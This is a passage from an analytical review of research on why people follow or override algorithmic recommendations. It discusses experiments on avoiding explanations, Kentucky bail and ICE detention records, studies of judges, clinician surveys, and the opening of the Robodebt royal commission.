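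Some participants earned a fixed bonus of 50 cents. The others earned $1 only if the borrower repaid, so they, like the lender, had an interest in repayment. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 percent of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation of them. Participants with the repayment bonus were more eager than the others to see the scores but more inclined to avoid the explanation. Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, puts the gap in avoidance at 8.8 percentage points.

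Efficient delegation can still explain the gap, even though a participant with money at stake should want more information about the risk. Someone who has decided to follow the score regardless of the reason for it saves time by skipping the explanation. Participants with the repayment bonus were more likely to have made that decision.

To test whether people were avoiding explanations in general, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender in one version with a meaningless detail. The preregistered plan in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025) was to show whether each borrower's phone number was odd or even. The gap nearly disappeared when race and gender were hidden, and it also shrank when Chan described the explanation as purely financial. People with the repayment bonus therefore seem to have been avoiding information about discrimination in particular.

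Even this result does not quite exclude efficient delegation. Participants on a fixed bonus could act on evidence of discrimination without losing any of it, so the explanation was useful to them, and it became less useful once race and gender were hidden. The gap between the two groups could have closed because these participants lost interest in the explanation, rather than because the others stopped avoiding it.

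When the explanation revealed that race and gender had contributed to a higher estimated risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, an increase of 40.6 percent. The result was the same after Chan accounted for how accurate they expected the system to be, so they had not simply lost faith in it. They apparently thought the recommendation was unfair. Some of the people who avoided the explanation would probably have reacted the same way, so wilful ignorance better explains at least part of the gap, but we can't tell from an average across participants how many would have done so.

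Observers could pay to reduce the earnings of loan officers who had accepted biased recommendations. They took an average of 13.3 percent from officers with the repayment bonus, and the penalties were 51 percent higher for officers who had chosen not to find out about the bias. Avoiding the explanation therefore did not protect officers from blame. This makes it somewhat more likely that they avoided it to protect their own view of themselves, although people often misjudge how others will react.

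### Skipping explanations for no moral reason

The conflict between money and fairness accounts for only a small part of the avoidance. More than half of the participants skipped the explanation when they had the choice, but the repayment bonus changed the avoidance rate by less than nine percentage points.

In Chan's second experiment, participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan, so they had only accuracy to think about. An AI system had labelled the borrower "high risk", and the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that gap had caused the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the two years studying full time for a professional certificate.

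After this news, the amount that people were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 percent, although the news should have made the explanation more valuable. The explanation could now show participants whether to discount the label. If the label was based on the gap in employment, the system had misread a harmless fact, but if it was based on something else, the warning still applied. The amount people were willing to pay rose, by 23.7 percent, only after Chan had guided them through this reasoning.

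The invented caseworker is in the same position. They recognise the deposits as a likely loan repayment, so it would help them most to learn whether the fraud flag is based on those deposits. A caseworker who doesn't ask may be avoiding an uncomfortable answer, or may not see why the question matters. The experiment suggests that people often fail to see this even when they have no guilt to avoid and could profit from a better prediction.

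It is not an efficient choice either, because these participants misjudged the explanation's value. This mistake does not fully account for the first experiment's results. Chan assigned the two kinds of bonus at random, so poor reasoning should have been equally common in both groups. It can explain why so many people skipped the explanation, but not why people with more to gain from the loan skipped it more often.

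### Systems that leave people less choice

Many employers tell employees how far they may depart from what the software recommends. *It's not my responsibility* (Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) tested whether tighter restrictions make employees treat customers worse. Participants played customer service staff at an invented hotel and answered emails by choosing between two replies, supposedly provided by a system called SmartAnswer. In a message, their manager told them that their performance ratings depended on bookings and revenue. The manager then told some participants that they could largely make their own decisions, and others that they had little freedom to do so.

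Four of the twelve emails posed a moral dilemma. In one, a guest had used loyalty points for a discount but still paid the full price. The two possible replies were to promise a refund of the $140 difference or to refuse one. In a preliminary check, 21 people rated the refusal as better for the employee's performance figures but much less ethical, so the task set self-interest against a moral standard.

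In the first experiment (276 people), participants with less autonomy more often chose replies that benefited the hotel at the customer's expense. In the second (256 people), participants with less autonomy also shifted responsibility away from themselves, which moral disengagement requires in addition to harmful choices. They felt less personally responsible for the harmful consequences of their decisions and placed more of the responsibility on an authority, which could be a person or the technology itself.

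Saved effort does not explain the difference, since refusing a refund took the same click as granting one. Participants with less autonomy also had no extra reason to trust the system's accuracy, because it offered both replies. But they did have a manager's instructions, which in the first experiment described following SmartAnswer as in their "best interests". They may have taken this as a hint that the manager wanted revenue and would punish anyone who gave it away, in which case they were obeying or avoiding blame. Jolly and colleagues removed the phrase for the second experiment.

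In the second experiment, Jolly and colleagues planned to ask about responsibility before the first dilemma and again at the end. If people with less autonomy already felt less responsible before the first dilemma, they could not have been excusing refusals they had not yet sent. The later answers are weaker evidence, because participants who had just cheated a customer had a reason to blame the manager or the software.

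People who have less control may also be right to feel less responsible. If a manager forbids caseworkers to reject fraud flags, the manager is responsible for much of what follows, and a caseworker who recognises this is not deceiving themselves. Moral disengagement requires people to excuse themselves more than their circumstances justify, so a low rating of one's own responsibility may not be a sign of it.

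In this case, however, the restriction should not have excused much. Participants in both groups could choose the fair reply, and because it also came from SmartAnswer, they could do so and still follow the system. Apart from any fear of the manager, those with less autonomy were about as free as the others to treat the guest fairly. If they felt much less responsible for refusing the refund, part of that feeling was probably a convenient mistake.

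The experiments vary how much freedom people have under the same software, so they do not show that the software itself matters. A hotel could restrict its staff just as tightly with a printed manual of approved replies, and staff might blame the manual just as easily. An experiment could test whether people find a machine easier to blame than a printed rule by giving one group the manual and another SmartAnswer, with the same replies and the same message from the manager.

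## Court records and other data from systems in use

In most experiments on blame, participants imagine a decision or have a few dollars at stake. Bail judges decide whether real people wait for trial at home or in jail, and courts record their decisions. Researchers can't tell some judges that they will be blamed for a mistake and others that they won't. But governments sometimes change what a system shows its users, and records from before and after the change show how people responded.

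### The Kentucky records

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and phones a judge within 24 hours. The judge does not see the defendant, but hears the officer describe the charges and the incident and decides on bail in a few minutes. Albright studied more than 130,000 of these decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. She calls bail lenient if the defendant did not have to post money to leave jail. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so a defendant who can't afford the sum cannot pay a company to post it.

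Judges heard only whether the score was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, a law took effect that recommended lenient bail only for low and moderate scores. The checklist and the levels stayed the same, so the law added a recommendation to a prediction that judges already had. Institutions usually introduce the prediction and the recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed people's decisions.

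Albright contrasts two theories of how recommendations affect judges. In the first, they only inform judges about risk. A "lenient bail" recommendation meant that the defendant's risk level was low or moderate, which the judge already knew, so under this theory it should not have changed decisions. In the second, a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. Albright calls this "reputational cover".

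In her model, judges care only about their reputation. Let D be the chance that a defendant stays in jail after the judge sets money bail, and d the cost to the judge of having jailed someone. Let M be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is arrested again, and m the blame that the judge then receives. The judge sets money bail if

D × d < M × m

Defendants who post bail and then misbehave add nothing to the left side, because their behaviour makes the judge's strictness look justified.

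Suppose that D is 0.5, d is 1, M is 0.1 and m is 6. The judge then loses 0.5 by setting money bail and 0.6 by setting lenient bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation reduces m, the blame, from 6 to 4, the loss from lenient bail falls to 0.4 and the judge chooses it, although the defendant is as risky as before. The second theory therefore predicts more lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk ones.

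In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, people are blamed more for a mistake if they went against a recommendation, while in Albright's they are blamed less if they followed one. Albright's model fits Kentucky better, because a judge who goes against a recommendation of leniency risks jailing someone who would have behaved well, and nobody can observe that mistake to blame the judge for it.

### Comparing defendants before and after the law

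Albright first used a method called differences-in-differences. She compared the change in lenient bail after June 2011 among low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. This kept her from crediting the law with the effect of something else, such as overcrowded jails, as long as it affected both groups equally.

Before the law, judges gave lenient bail in 31 percent of the low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards the rate rose by 15 to 17 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about 50 percent. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. The records start less than three months before the law, because the state had changed the checklist's scoring in March. The two groups moved in parallel during those months, but that is a short time in which to detect a trend.

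Her second method, differences-in-discontinuities, focuses on defendants near the cutoff. Someone with a score of 13 is hardly less risky than someone with a score of 14, but after June 2011 only the first received a recommendation of leniency. Judges were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to give lenient bail just below the cutoff than just above it. The recommendation explains only part of this gap, because defendants just above the cutoff were also labeled "high risk" and were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40 percent over the 16 percent rate of lenient bail for defendants with a score of 14.

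The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, so part of the change could come from judges hearing the prediction for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already been using the risk level, Albright looked at the boundary between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The gap in lenient bail at this boundary was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. If the label had the same effect on everyone who heard it, judges must have been using it in about 80 percent of cases (7.9/9.9) before the law.

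The remaining 20 percent of cases can account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The "high risk" label could have caused at most 8.1 points of the gap at the upper cutoff, because 80 percent of 8.1 is 6.5, the whole gap before the law. The recommendation's own effect is therefore at least 6.2 − 0.2 × 8.1, or 4.6 points. From this, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. That range is less certain than it looks because it treats the 80 percent figure as exact, and that figure comes from the same few months of early data.

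She also looked at people with no risk factors who were arrested for misdemeanours, which are minor offences. A judge can see without a checklist that such a person is low-risk, yet judges required money bail from a third of them before the law took effect. The rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points in this group too.

| Defendants | Lenient bail before the law | Estimated rise, in points | Relative rise |
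|---|---|---|---|
| All with low or moderate risk | 31% | 15–17 | about 50% |
| Score of 0 | 60% | 14.8 | 25% |
| Score of 13 | 18% | 10.1 | nearly 60% |
| At the cutoff, after adjustment | 16% | 4.6–6.2 | 30–40% |
| Misdemeanour and no risk factors | 66% | about 15 | 22% |

The estimates are good evidence that recommendations influence judges in ways beyond informing them about risk. Hearing that the legislature recommended release could tell judges nothing about the risk posed by a first-time shoplifter with a steady job.

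### Other reasons to follow the recommendation

Ruling out the first theory does not establish the second, because a recommendation can change judges' behaviour without informing them about risk or protecting them from blame. Judges may have inferred from it what the legislature wanted. Albright calls it a recommendation, but the law's wording is stronger. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), the court "shall order" the release of a low-risk defendant and "shall release" a moderate-risk one. A judge who released more people after reading that may have been obeying the law, or accepting that elected legislators are entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear.

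However, judges did not treat the law as a strict order. The same section leaves the court to consider whether the defendant is a flight risk or a danger, which gives judges a way to justify money bail. *Arguing the Algorithm* (2020) quotes a 2018 brief by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, which found that the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Obedience to the law could still explain the increase, but most judges were willing to disregard the recommendation when they disagreed with it.

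The law may also have made it more work for judges to set money bail. Albright reports that a judge could override the recommendation with a few words on the phone, but the Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy (2011), which represents poor defendants, told its lawyers that a judge now needed written findings and that an appeal court should check whether the evidence supported them. This was an advocate's interpretation, and the section on release requires written reasons only if the judge refuses a new credit of $100 towards bail for each day in jail. However, a separate section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) did require a written order to refuse release on some drug charges.

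Saying a few words on the phone takes little effort. Writing an order that a higher court may overturn takes more, and the judge also risks blame if the order is overturned. Comparing drug charges that required a written order with similar charges that did not would help separate effort from the other reasons for following the recommendation. If lenient bail rose much more for the charges that required a written order, efficient delegation would explain part of the effect. Otherwise it explains little, because judges heard the same description of the case whether or not they followed the recommendation, so following it saved them no investigation.

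Other parts of the law could also have reduced the use of money bail. The law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, but Albright excluded the affected cases. It also capped bail for most misdemeanours at the amount of the fine and court costs, as the Kentucky Department of Public Advocacy explains, and judges might not have bothered to ask for such small sums. The cap did not apply to anyone the court found to be a flight risk or a danger, so it probably affected low-risk defendants more than the high-risk defendants in the comparison group. The misdemeanour cases with no risk factors are therefore a less reliable test than they seem. The comparison at the cutoff is less affected by this problem, because defendants with scores of 13 and 14 faced more similar charges.

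Those misdemeanour cases also fit the theory of reputational cover only loosely, because cover benefits a judge little when the defendant will almost certainly behave. If the chance of misconduct is 2 percent, reducing the blame from 6 to 4 gives the judge an expected benefit of only 0.04, compared with 0.2 in the earlier example. The effect could still be large if many judges were close to indifferent about these defendants. But a busy judge might also have agreed to whatever the officer described as normal, which would increase lenient bail for safe and risky defendants alike.

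The law's effect faded, which several of these explanations do not easily account for. According to The Intercept (2020), which reported on an earlier study by Stevenson, release without bail initially rose by 13 percentage points, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016. Judges may have returned to old habits once the law was no longer new. They may also have found that the recommendation protected them from blame less than they had hoped, as Ozer and colleagues' survey on public blame of judges would suggest. Kentucky also replaced its checklist in July 2013, so the new tool may explain part of the decline.

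### Reputational cover and the judge's conscience

If Albright's interpretation is right, Kentucky's judges were avoiding blame. Her model includes the public's reaction to a mistake but not judges' feelings of guilt, so her results don't show whether judges felt less responsible for the people they released.

The recommendation may have made it easier for judges to follow their consciences, whereas moral disengagement lets people do what they think is wrong. Bail is legally supposed to be the lowest amount that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. A judge who jailed harmless people for fear of bad press was falling short of that standard, and had less to fear from releasing them once the legislature shared the blame.

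Some judges probably did think release was wrong. Albright cites a report that New York judges, after attempts to reform bail there, "routinely stated" in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. That sounds like displacement of responsibility, but the judges were speaking in public, where they had good reason to say it however they felt. The report shows that they wanted protection from blame, but not whether citing the law eased their consciences.

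Albright's other examples involve recommendations to be harsh. After a man released on low bail in Milwaukee committed a lethal crime, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had been inconsistent with the risk assessment. A school therapist who used a similar tool asked how anyone who had been told that a patient was high-risk was "just going to let them go". The invented caseworker who sees a fraud flag is in the therapist's position. If the benefits office also displayed "keep paying" beside claims that the software rated safe, Albright's theory predicts that caseworkers would suspend fewer of them, because someone else would share the blame for a missed fraud.

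These effects may not have required a machine. Kentucky's checklist existed before the law, and judges got their cover from the legislature's decision about how to use the scores. Albright compares the recommendation with sentencing guidelines, which American courts have used for decades. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence, and found that judges' sentences shifted in the direction of the mistakes. A printed guideline with official authority can apparently influence judges much as software does.

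### When the tool stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the opposite change in June 2017, when it removed the option to recommend release from its risk assessment tool. Officers use the tool when deciding whether to detain people who may face deportation. It assesses the risk that a person will flee or pose a danger, and after the change it could still recommend detention or referral to a supervisor. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions just before and just after the change. The share of people released fell from about 10 percent to about 5 percent.

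After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. An efficient delegator who knew this would have given the recommendation less weight, because a recommendation to detain carries less information when the tool can no longer recommend release. But officers overrode the tool only slightly more often than before. Hausman concludes that lower-level officials may do little to adjust how much they rely on an algorithm based on how well it predicts.

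Many officers may have agreed with the tool. Before the change, they overrode well over half of its recommendations to release people but almost none of its recommendations to detain them, which suggests that they already leaned towards detention. Agreement can't explain why releases halved after the change, but officers' lack of freedom to release people can. ICE officers answer to supervisors, who became more likely to overrule release decisions after the change, so an officer who expected to be overruled had little reason to try to release someone.

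Judges are more independent than ICE officers, and they override recommendations much more often. In research by Stevenson and Doleac that Hausman cites, judges rejected 57 percent of recommendations for diversion, an alternative to incarceration, and 27 percent of recommendations against it. The contrast suggests that the user's position in an organisation affects deference at least as much as the software. The ICE records are also a poor test of why people defer to machines, because an officer who accepts the software's recommendation may be following management's policy, as the job requires.

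The theory of reputational cover can explain both the Kentucky and ICE results. Officials in Kentucky became more lenient when the government gave them cover for leniency, and officials at ICE became harsher when it withdrew that cover. But ICE also changed the tool's scores for flight risk and reduced referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. Hausman acknowledges that he can't use his data to separate the effect of the scores from that of the recommendations.

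### Judges who deferred too little

Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The data cover October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention.

Judges who release more defendants usually see more of them miss court or commit crimes, which may reflect leniency rather than poor judgment. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Because the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, they could estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released by looking at similar people whom more lenient judges had released.

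On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done at least as well by overriding at random. Only the best 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

Efficient delegation does not easily explain these overrides. Under the acceptance rule, someone less accurate than the machine should follow it even if judging alone takes no effort. Most of these judges did extra work and made worse decisions, which is reasonable only if they wrongly believed that they were adding something. They had little chance to correct that belief, because a judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment made a similar mistake by trusting their own research too much.

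The weaker judges gave too much weight to details that predicted little, such as an address in another state. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to a memorable but uninformative event. Albright points out that fear of blame would produce the same behaviour, since a shocking arrest could draw public attention to lenient judges. If that explanation is right, the judges knew that the risk had not changed but rejected the algorithm's advice to avoid blame.

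Strong and weak judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. A benefits office that tracked only how often its caseworkers overrode fraud flags therefore could not tell its best caseworkers from its worst.

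### When the public is watching

Elections change how closely the public watches judges without changing the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Fear of blame predicts this pattern, but efficient delegation in its usual sense does not, because the algorithm did not become temporarily more accurate and its advice did not become harder to check.

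Misconduct hardly changed, though it should have fallen if public scrutiny had made the judges more careful and so more likely to follow good advice. But the finding doesn't prove that judges used the algorithm to avoid blame. A judge facing voters might want to look tough on crime and detain more people whatever the algorithm recommended. If judges also followed release recommendations more often before elections, a wish to avoid blame would be the better explanation. Rejecting more of them would instead suggest that judges wanted to look tough.

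Machines can also make people's mistakes more embarrassing. In professional tennis, a player can challenge an umpire's call, and a ball-tracking system then shows everyone whether the call was right. Albright cites a 2024 paper by David Almog and colleagues, *AI oversight and human mistakes*, as evidence that mistakes have worse consequences for people when AI can publicly overrule them. The umpire decides first, so there is no recommendation to follow or blame, but there is a risk of being publicly corrected by a machine that the crowd believes.

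A tennis call is also unusually well suited to this kind of correction, because the ball was either in or out and everyone can see the answer within seconds. A fraud flag on a benefits claim does not establish whether the claim is fraudulent. If an office still treated the flag as the right answer and marked every override as an error, its caseworkers would have the same reason as umpires to avoid disagreeing with the machine, but without the umpires' assurance that it is right.

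### A tool that judges ignored

Some systems get almost no deference. In 2020 Pennsylvania told its criminal courts to consult the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which uses factors such as age and previous convictions to estimate whether someone will reoffend. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials and found that judges routinely ignored the instrument. They called it "useless" and "a waste of time", and some did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it.

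Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason judges dismissed the tool. Several worried about racial bias, and one objected to being treated as "a robot". But most wanted more data when sentencing, and even some enthusiasts for risk assessment dismissed this tool. Years of public opposition had led the state's sentencing commission to remove the risk scores from what judges saw. For defendants at either end of the risk scale, the tool only advised the judge to order more information, usually a background report. A report could take 60 days, and in many counties the judge could learn the same information by talking to the defendant.

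Efficient delegation predicts that judges would ignore such advice, because following it would have taken time and added little. Pruss quotes a judge who refused to leave a defendant in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". This judge knew the harm that following the program would do and accepted responsibility for preventing it. The advice would have given a judge little excuse anyway, because a judge who is told to gather more information still has to choose the sentence and cannot shift blame for it onto the recommendation.

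The interviews therefore don't support one explanation over the other, but they do show that a tool can fail to influence people for reasons outside both. The pandemic disrupted the commission's efforts to tell judges about the tool, and one judge did not know whether its advice would arrive by email. Someone counting Pennsylvania's sentences might have inferred widespread aversion to algorithms among judges who had never received the advice.

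### Motives in the records

Kentucky's records contain the risk level and the judge's decision, but even they leave out what the officer and the judge said to each other. Albright learned what officers usually report by listening to eight sample calls from 2019, but a defendant's file does not show whether the judge hesitated or had already decided before hearing the recommendation.

Her comparisons give a rough estimate of how much agreement the law produced. If lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 31 to about 46 percent, then even without the law, judges would have granted it to about two-thirds of the defendants who received it afterward. The law probably made the difference for the remaining third, but nobody can identify those defendants, so researchers can't ask the judges why they changed their minds about them.

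Judges' written reasons are limited evidence of how they actually decided, because judges choose them to fit the law. Kentucky's rules encourage judges to cite "flight risk," whatever their real concern. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that judges also invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The file looks the same whether a high score persuaded the judge to jail someone or the judge had already decided to and then mentioned the score.

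These records don't show whether people felt guilty. A judge who felt guilty about jailing a defendant and one who blamed the algorithm and forgot the case would both be recorded as following a recommendation to detain. Records can establish that people respond to public scrutiny or to a legislature's support, as the bail data suggest, but researchers have to ask the people who followed a system to learn whether they felt less responsible.

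## Interviews, surveys and public inquiries

*Decoding decision delegation to artificial intelligence* (2024), by Elena Freisinger and Sabrina Schneider, combined experiments about layoffs with interviews. According to Hüholt and Szech, the interviewees' main reason for delegating to an AI system was relief from responsibility.

In one study, participants imagined that their company was closing a site and that they had to choose which employees to dismiss. Some had this task as part of their own job, while others were standing in for a sick colleague. They could leave the choice to an AI system trained to make rationally optimal decisions. According to *Forscherin ortet noch viel Lernbedarf bei KI-Nutzung*, a stol.it news report on the study, 58.5 percent of those deciding in their own right and 49.3 percent of the stand-ins were willing to leave it to the AI.

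Moral disengagement could explain this gap, since a stand-in already has an excuse and has less need to use the machine as one. *Are we delegating responsibility to AI* (2026), from Schneider's university, FHV, instead says that stand-ins hold back because their responsibility towards other people comes first. If so, feeling more responsible makes people less likely to delegate, but the percentages fit both explanations.

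The interviews also support more than one explanation. Interviewees described the AI system as fair and better than people at analysing large amounts of data, which are both reasons for efficient delegation. "Relief" could mean being spared the distress of choosing who loses a job, and someone might want that while fully accepting responsibility for the result. No one actually lost a job, so this motive was easy to admit, as it seems to have been when donations were hypothetical in Hüholt and Szech's experiment.

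Freisinger and Schneider also asked people to imagine being affected by the layoffs. According to stol.it, 36 percent accepted decisions made by the AI system, but in the interviews 56 percent rejected such decisions as "heartless". They objected that an AI system cannot take responsibility for the consequences, and expected a human manager to do so personally. A manager who delegated the layoffs for relief might therefore feel better without persuading the people laid off to accept the decision.

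### What officials and clinicians report

Officials who use algorithms at work often say they don't defer to them. *From Satisficing to Artificing*, Snow's interview study of front-line officials, found that most combined the algorithm's output with their own judgment. Ignoring the algorithm was the next most common response, and deference was rare.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, similarly found that child welfare caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to match a risk score. The caseworkers said that the algorithm put too much weight on historical data and particular risk factors and did not account for context. Like most of the Pennsylvania judges Pruss interviewed, they did not object to algorithms on principle. These complaints are about accuracy, so they fit efficient delegation.

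Professionals have a reason to tell an interviewer that they think for themselves. A caseworker who confirms nearly every flag the software raises might sincerely say they combine it with their own judgment. An interviewer can't tell whether officials who feel independent actually are without records of how often they override the software. In Polish job centres, for example, clerks rejected fewer than 1 in 100 of the profiles their software assigned.

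Clinicians' answers show why researchers should ask about accuracy, workload and liability separately. The British clinicians, administrators and developers interviewed for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* thought AI could save time and improve diagnoses, but they repeatedly raised the question of who would be responsible for a mistake. Most said the clinician should ultimately be responsible, though one doctor wondered how much to blame the developers for wrong advice.

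People can trust a system and still want humans to oversee its decisions. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, a survey of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia, 82.1 percent said they trusted AI recommendations, but 63.7 percent thought that AI would always need human oversight. Answers to such general questions provide little evidence of what a doctor would do with a doubtful recommendation at the end of a long shift. Some respondents may also have had no experience with these systems. Most of the 498 physicians surveyed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* worked in radiology, where such software is common, but only 32.1 percent of the 498 used AI for medical purposes.

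Fear of liability could make doctors more or less likely to follow AI. Some of the physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position if they disagreed with a recommendation, such as one from a program that predicts suicide. But one said that if a psychiatrist trusts the machine and the patient dies, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". In terms of the extended acceptance rule, this psychiatrist expects no relief from following the machine, while colleagues expect extra blame for overriding it.

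In Jordan, unclear liability had the opposite effect. Almost all the clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* agreed that the lack of legal rules made them less willing to rely on AI. One consultant psychiatrist expected to be liable for following a wrong recommendation and compared AI-assisted decisions to "standing on sand". Legal protection would lead doctors with this fear to defer more, even if the software became no more accurate.

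In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, American laypeople and German physicians judged a fictional doctor's treatment decision. When the AI system recommended standard care, they considered the decision more reasonable if the doctor followed the advice. When it recommended unusual care, accepting or rejecting the advice made no significant difference. So a doctor who rejects an unusual recommendation in favour of standard care may have less to fear than the interviewees supposed, though a court could judge more harshly after a real death.

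### Credit for success and blame for failure

Passlack, Hammerschmidt and Posegga (2025) describe earlier research in which people who followed algorithmic advice tended to claim responsibility for successes and shift the blame for failures. Someone who honestly believes that the machine made a decision should also give it the credit for a good outcome. The same researchers have studied how people assign responsibility using vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary situations, in *How Leaders’ Morality Influences Their Responsibility Perceptions When Relying on Algorithmic Advice* (2025) and *It was(n’t) me* (2024), which is about managers.

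The asymmetry suggests that people adjust their view of who made the decision in whichever direction suits them. It does not show why they followed the advice, because they assign credit or blame only once they know the outcome.

Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, tested whether people use a machine as an excuse more for themselves than for others. In the first of their three experiments, 391 Americans read about the owner of a self-driving Tesla who chose the car's "Assertive" mode. The car then hit a pedestrian. The owner was either the participant or a person called Alex. Participants judged the owner on a scale from −50 (very bad, or a lot of blame) to 50, and gave themselves an average of −32.6 and Alex −36.0. They also rated the car's capacity to perceive and act for itself at 3.9 out of 7 when they were the owner, and 3.5 when Alex was.

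Dong and Bocian take the higher rating of the car as a sign that people hold it more responsible for their own accidents. The rating is a loose measure of responsibility, since a car that perceives its surroundings well could still be only a tool. Participants also judged themselves slightly more kindly when a car in "Chill" mode avoided an accident, so some of the leniency was ordinary self-flattery. They still blamed themselves heavily for the crash, as the difference was about three points on a hundred-point scale.

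Other experiments find little sign that people shift blame to AI. In *My Fault, Not AI's Fault* (Du, Lins and colleagues, 2024), the 466 participants held mainly themselves accountable after both success and failure when they used a generative AI system, though they also assigned some accountability to others.

Researchers at Poznań University of Economics and Business in Poland gave more than 400 managers a dilemma about using sensitive personal information to choose between job candidates. Managers took more responsibility for possible ethical violations when an algorithm recommended using the information than when the human resources department did, according to the university's *Me and the Other. Why we can’t blame the algorithm*. In ethically neutral situations, the source of the recommendation made no difference. *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from the same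 university, reports that marketing managers also felt more responsible when AI was involved in a questionable decision.

These results agree with those of Nyilasy and colleagues on bank-loan teams, although their participants also assigned extra responsibility to an AI system's human teammate when the error was a minor filing mistake. The increase was 11 points out of 100, compared with 14 for serious misconduct.

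The findings are compatible because the researchers made different comparisons. Dong and Bocian compared people's judgments of themselves with their judgments of others, while the Polish researchers compared an algorithm with human colleagues. A manager might blame a machine a little more readily for their own mistakes than for someone else's, but still much prefer to blame a colleague.

People may find it easier to blame software when it is called a colleague. Fortune (2026) describes a study by the consulting firm BCG in which more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals reviewed the same document, which contained several errors. Some thought a human employee had written it, some thought an AI tool had, and others thought an AI "employee" with a name had. The last group found fewer errors and felt less accountable. They may have checked less because they felt less responsible,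 or because a named AI employee sounded more competent.

### The Robodebt royal commission

Witnesses at public inquiries can describe decisions that harmed real people. Unlike participants in these experiments, who had nothing to lose by accepting blame, they may lose their careers if they accept it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The software compared the earnings people declared each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't explain why, it could spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the average.

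Suppose someone received benefits for six months, then found a job and earned $26,000 in the rest of the year. That averages $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so this person appears to have hidden $13,000 of earnings while on benefits, despite having declared everything correctly. The law based benefits on actual earnings in each fortnight, and in November 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not establish a debt from an average alone. By then it had claimed more than $1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people in this way.

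Robodebt was mostly a case of managers delegating to an automated system rather than staff deferring to one. Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for payslips. At its height, the scheme started about that many cases in a week, often without an officer reviewing the debt. The department saved money on verification by leaving it to welfare recipients, who had to find payslips from several years earlier.

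The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It identified many people who could have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging income did not comply with the law, but the 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention their advice. From 2017, the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not change the scheme or lodge an appeal, which would have brought the rulings to public attention.

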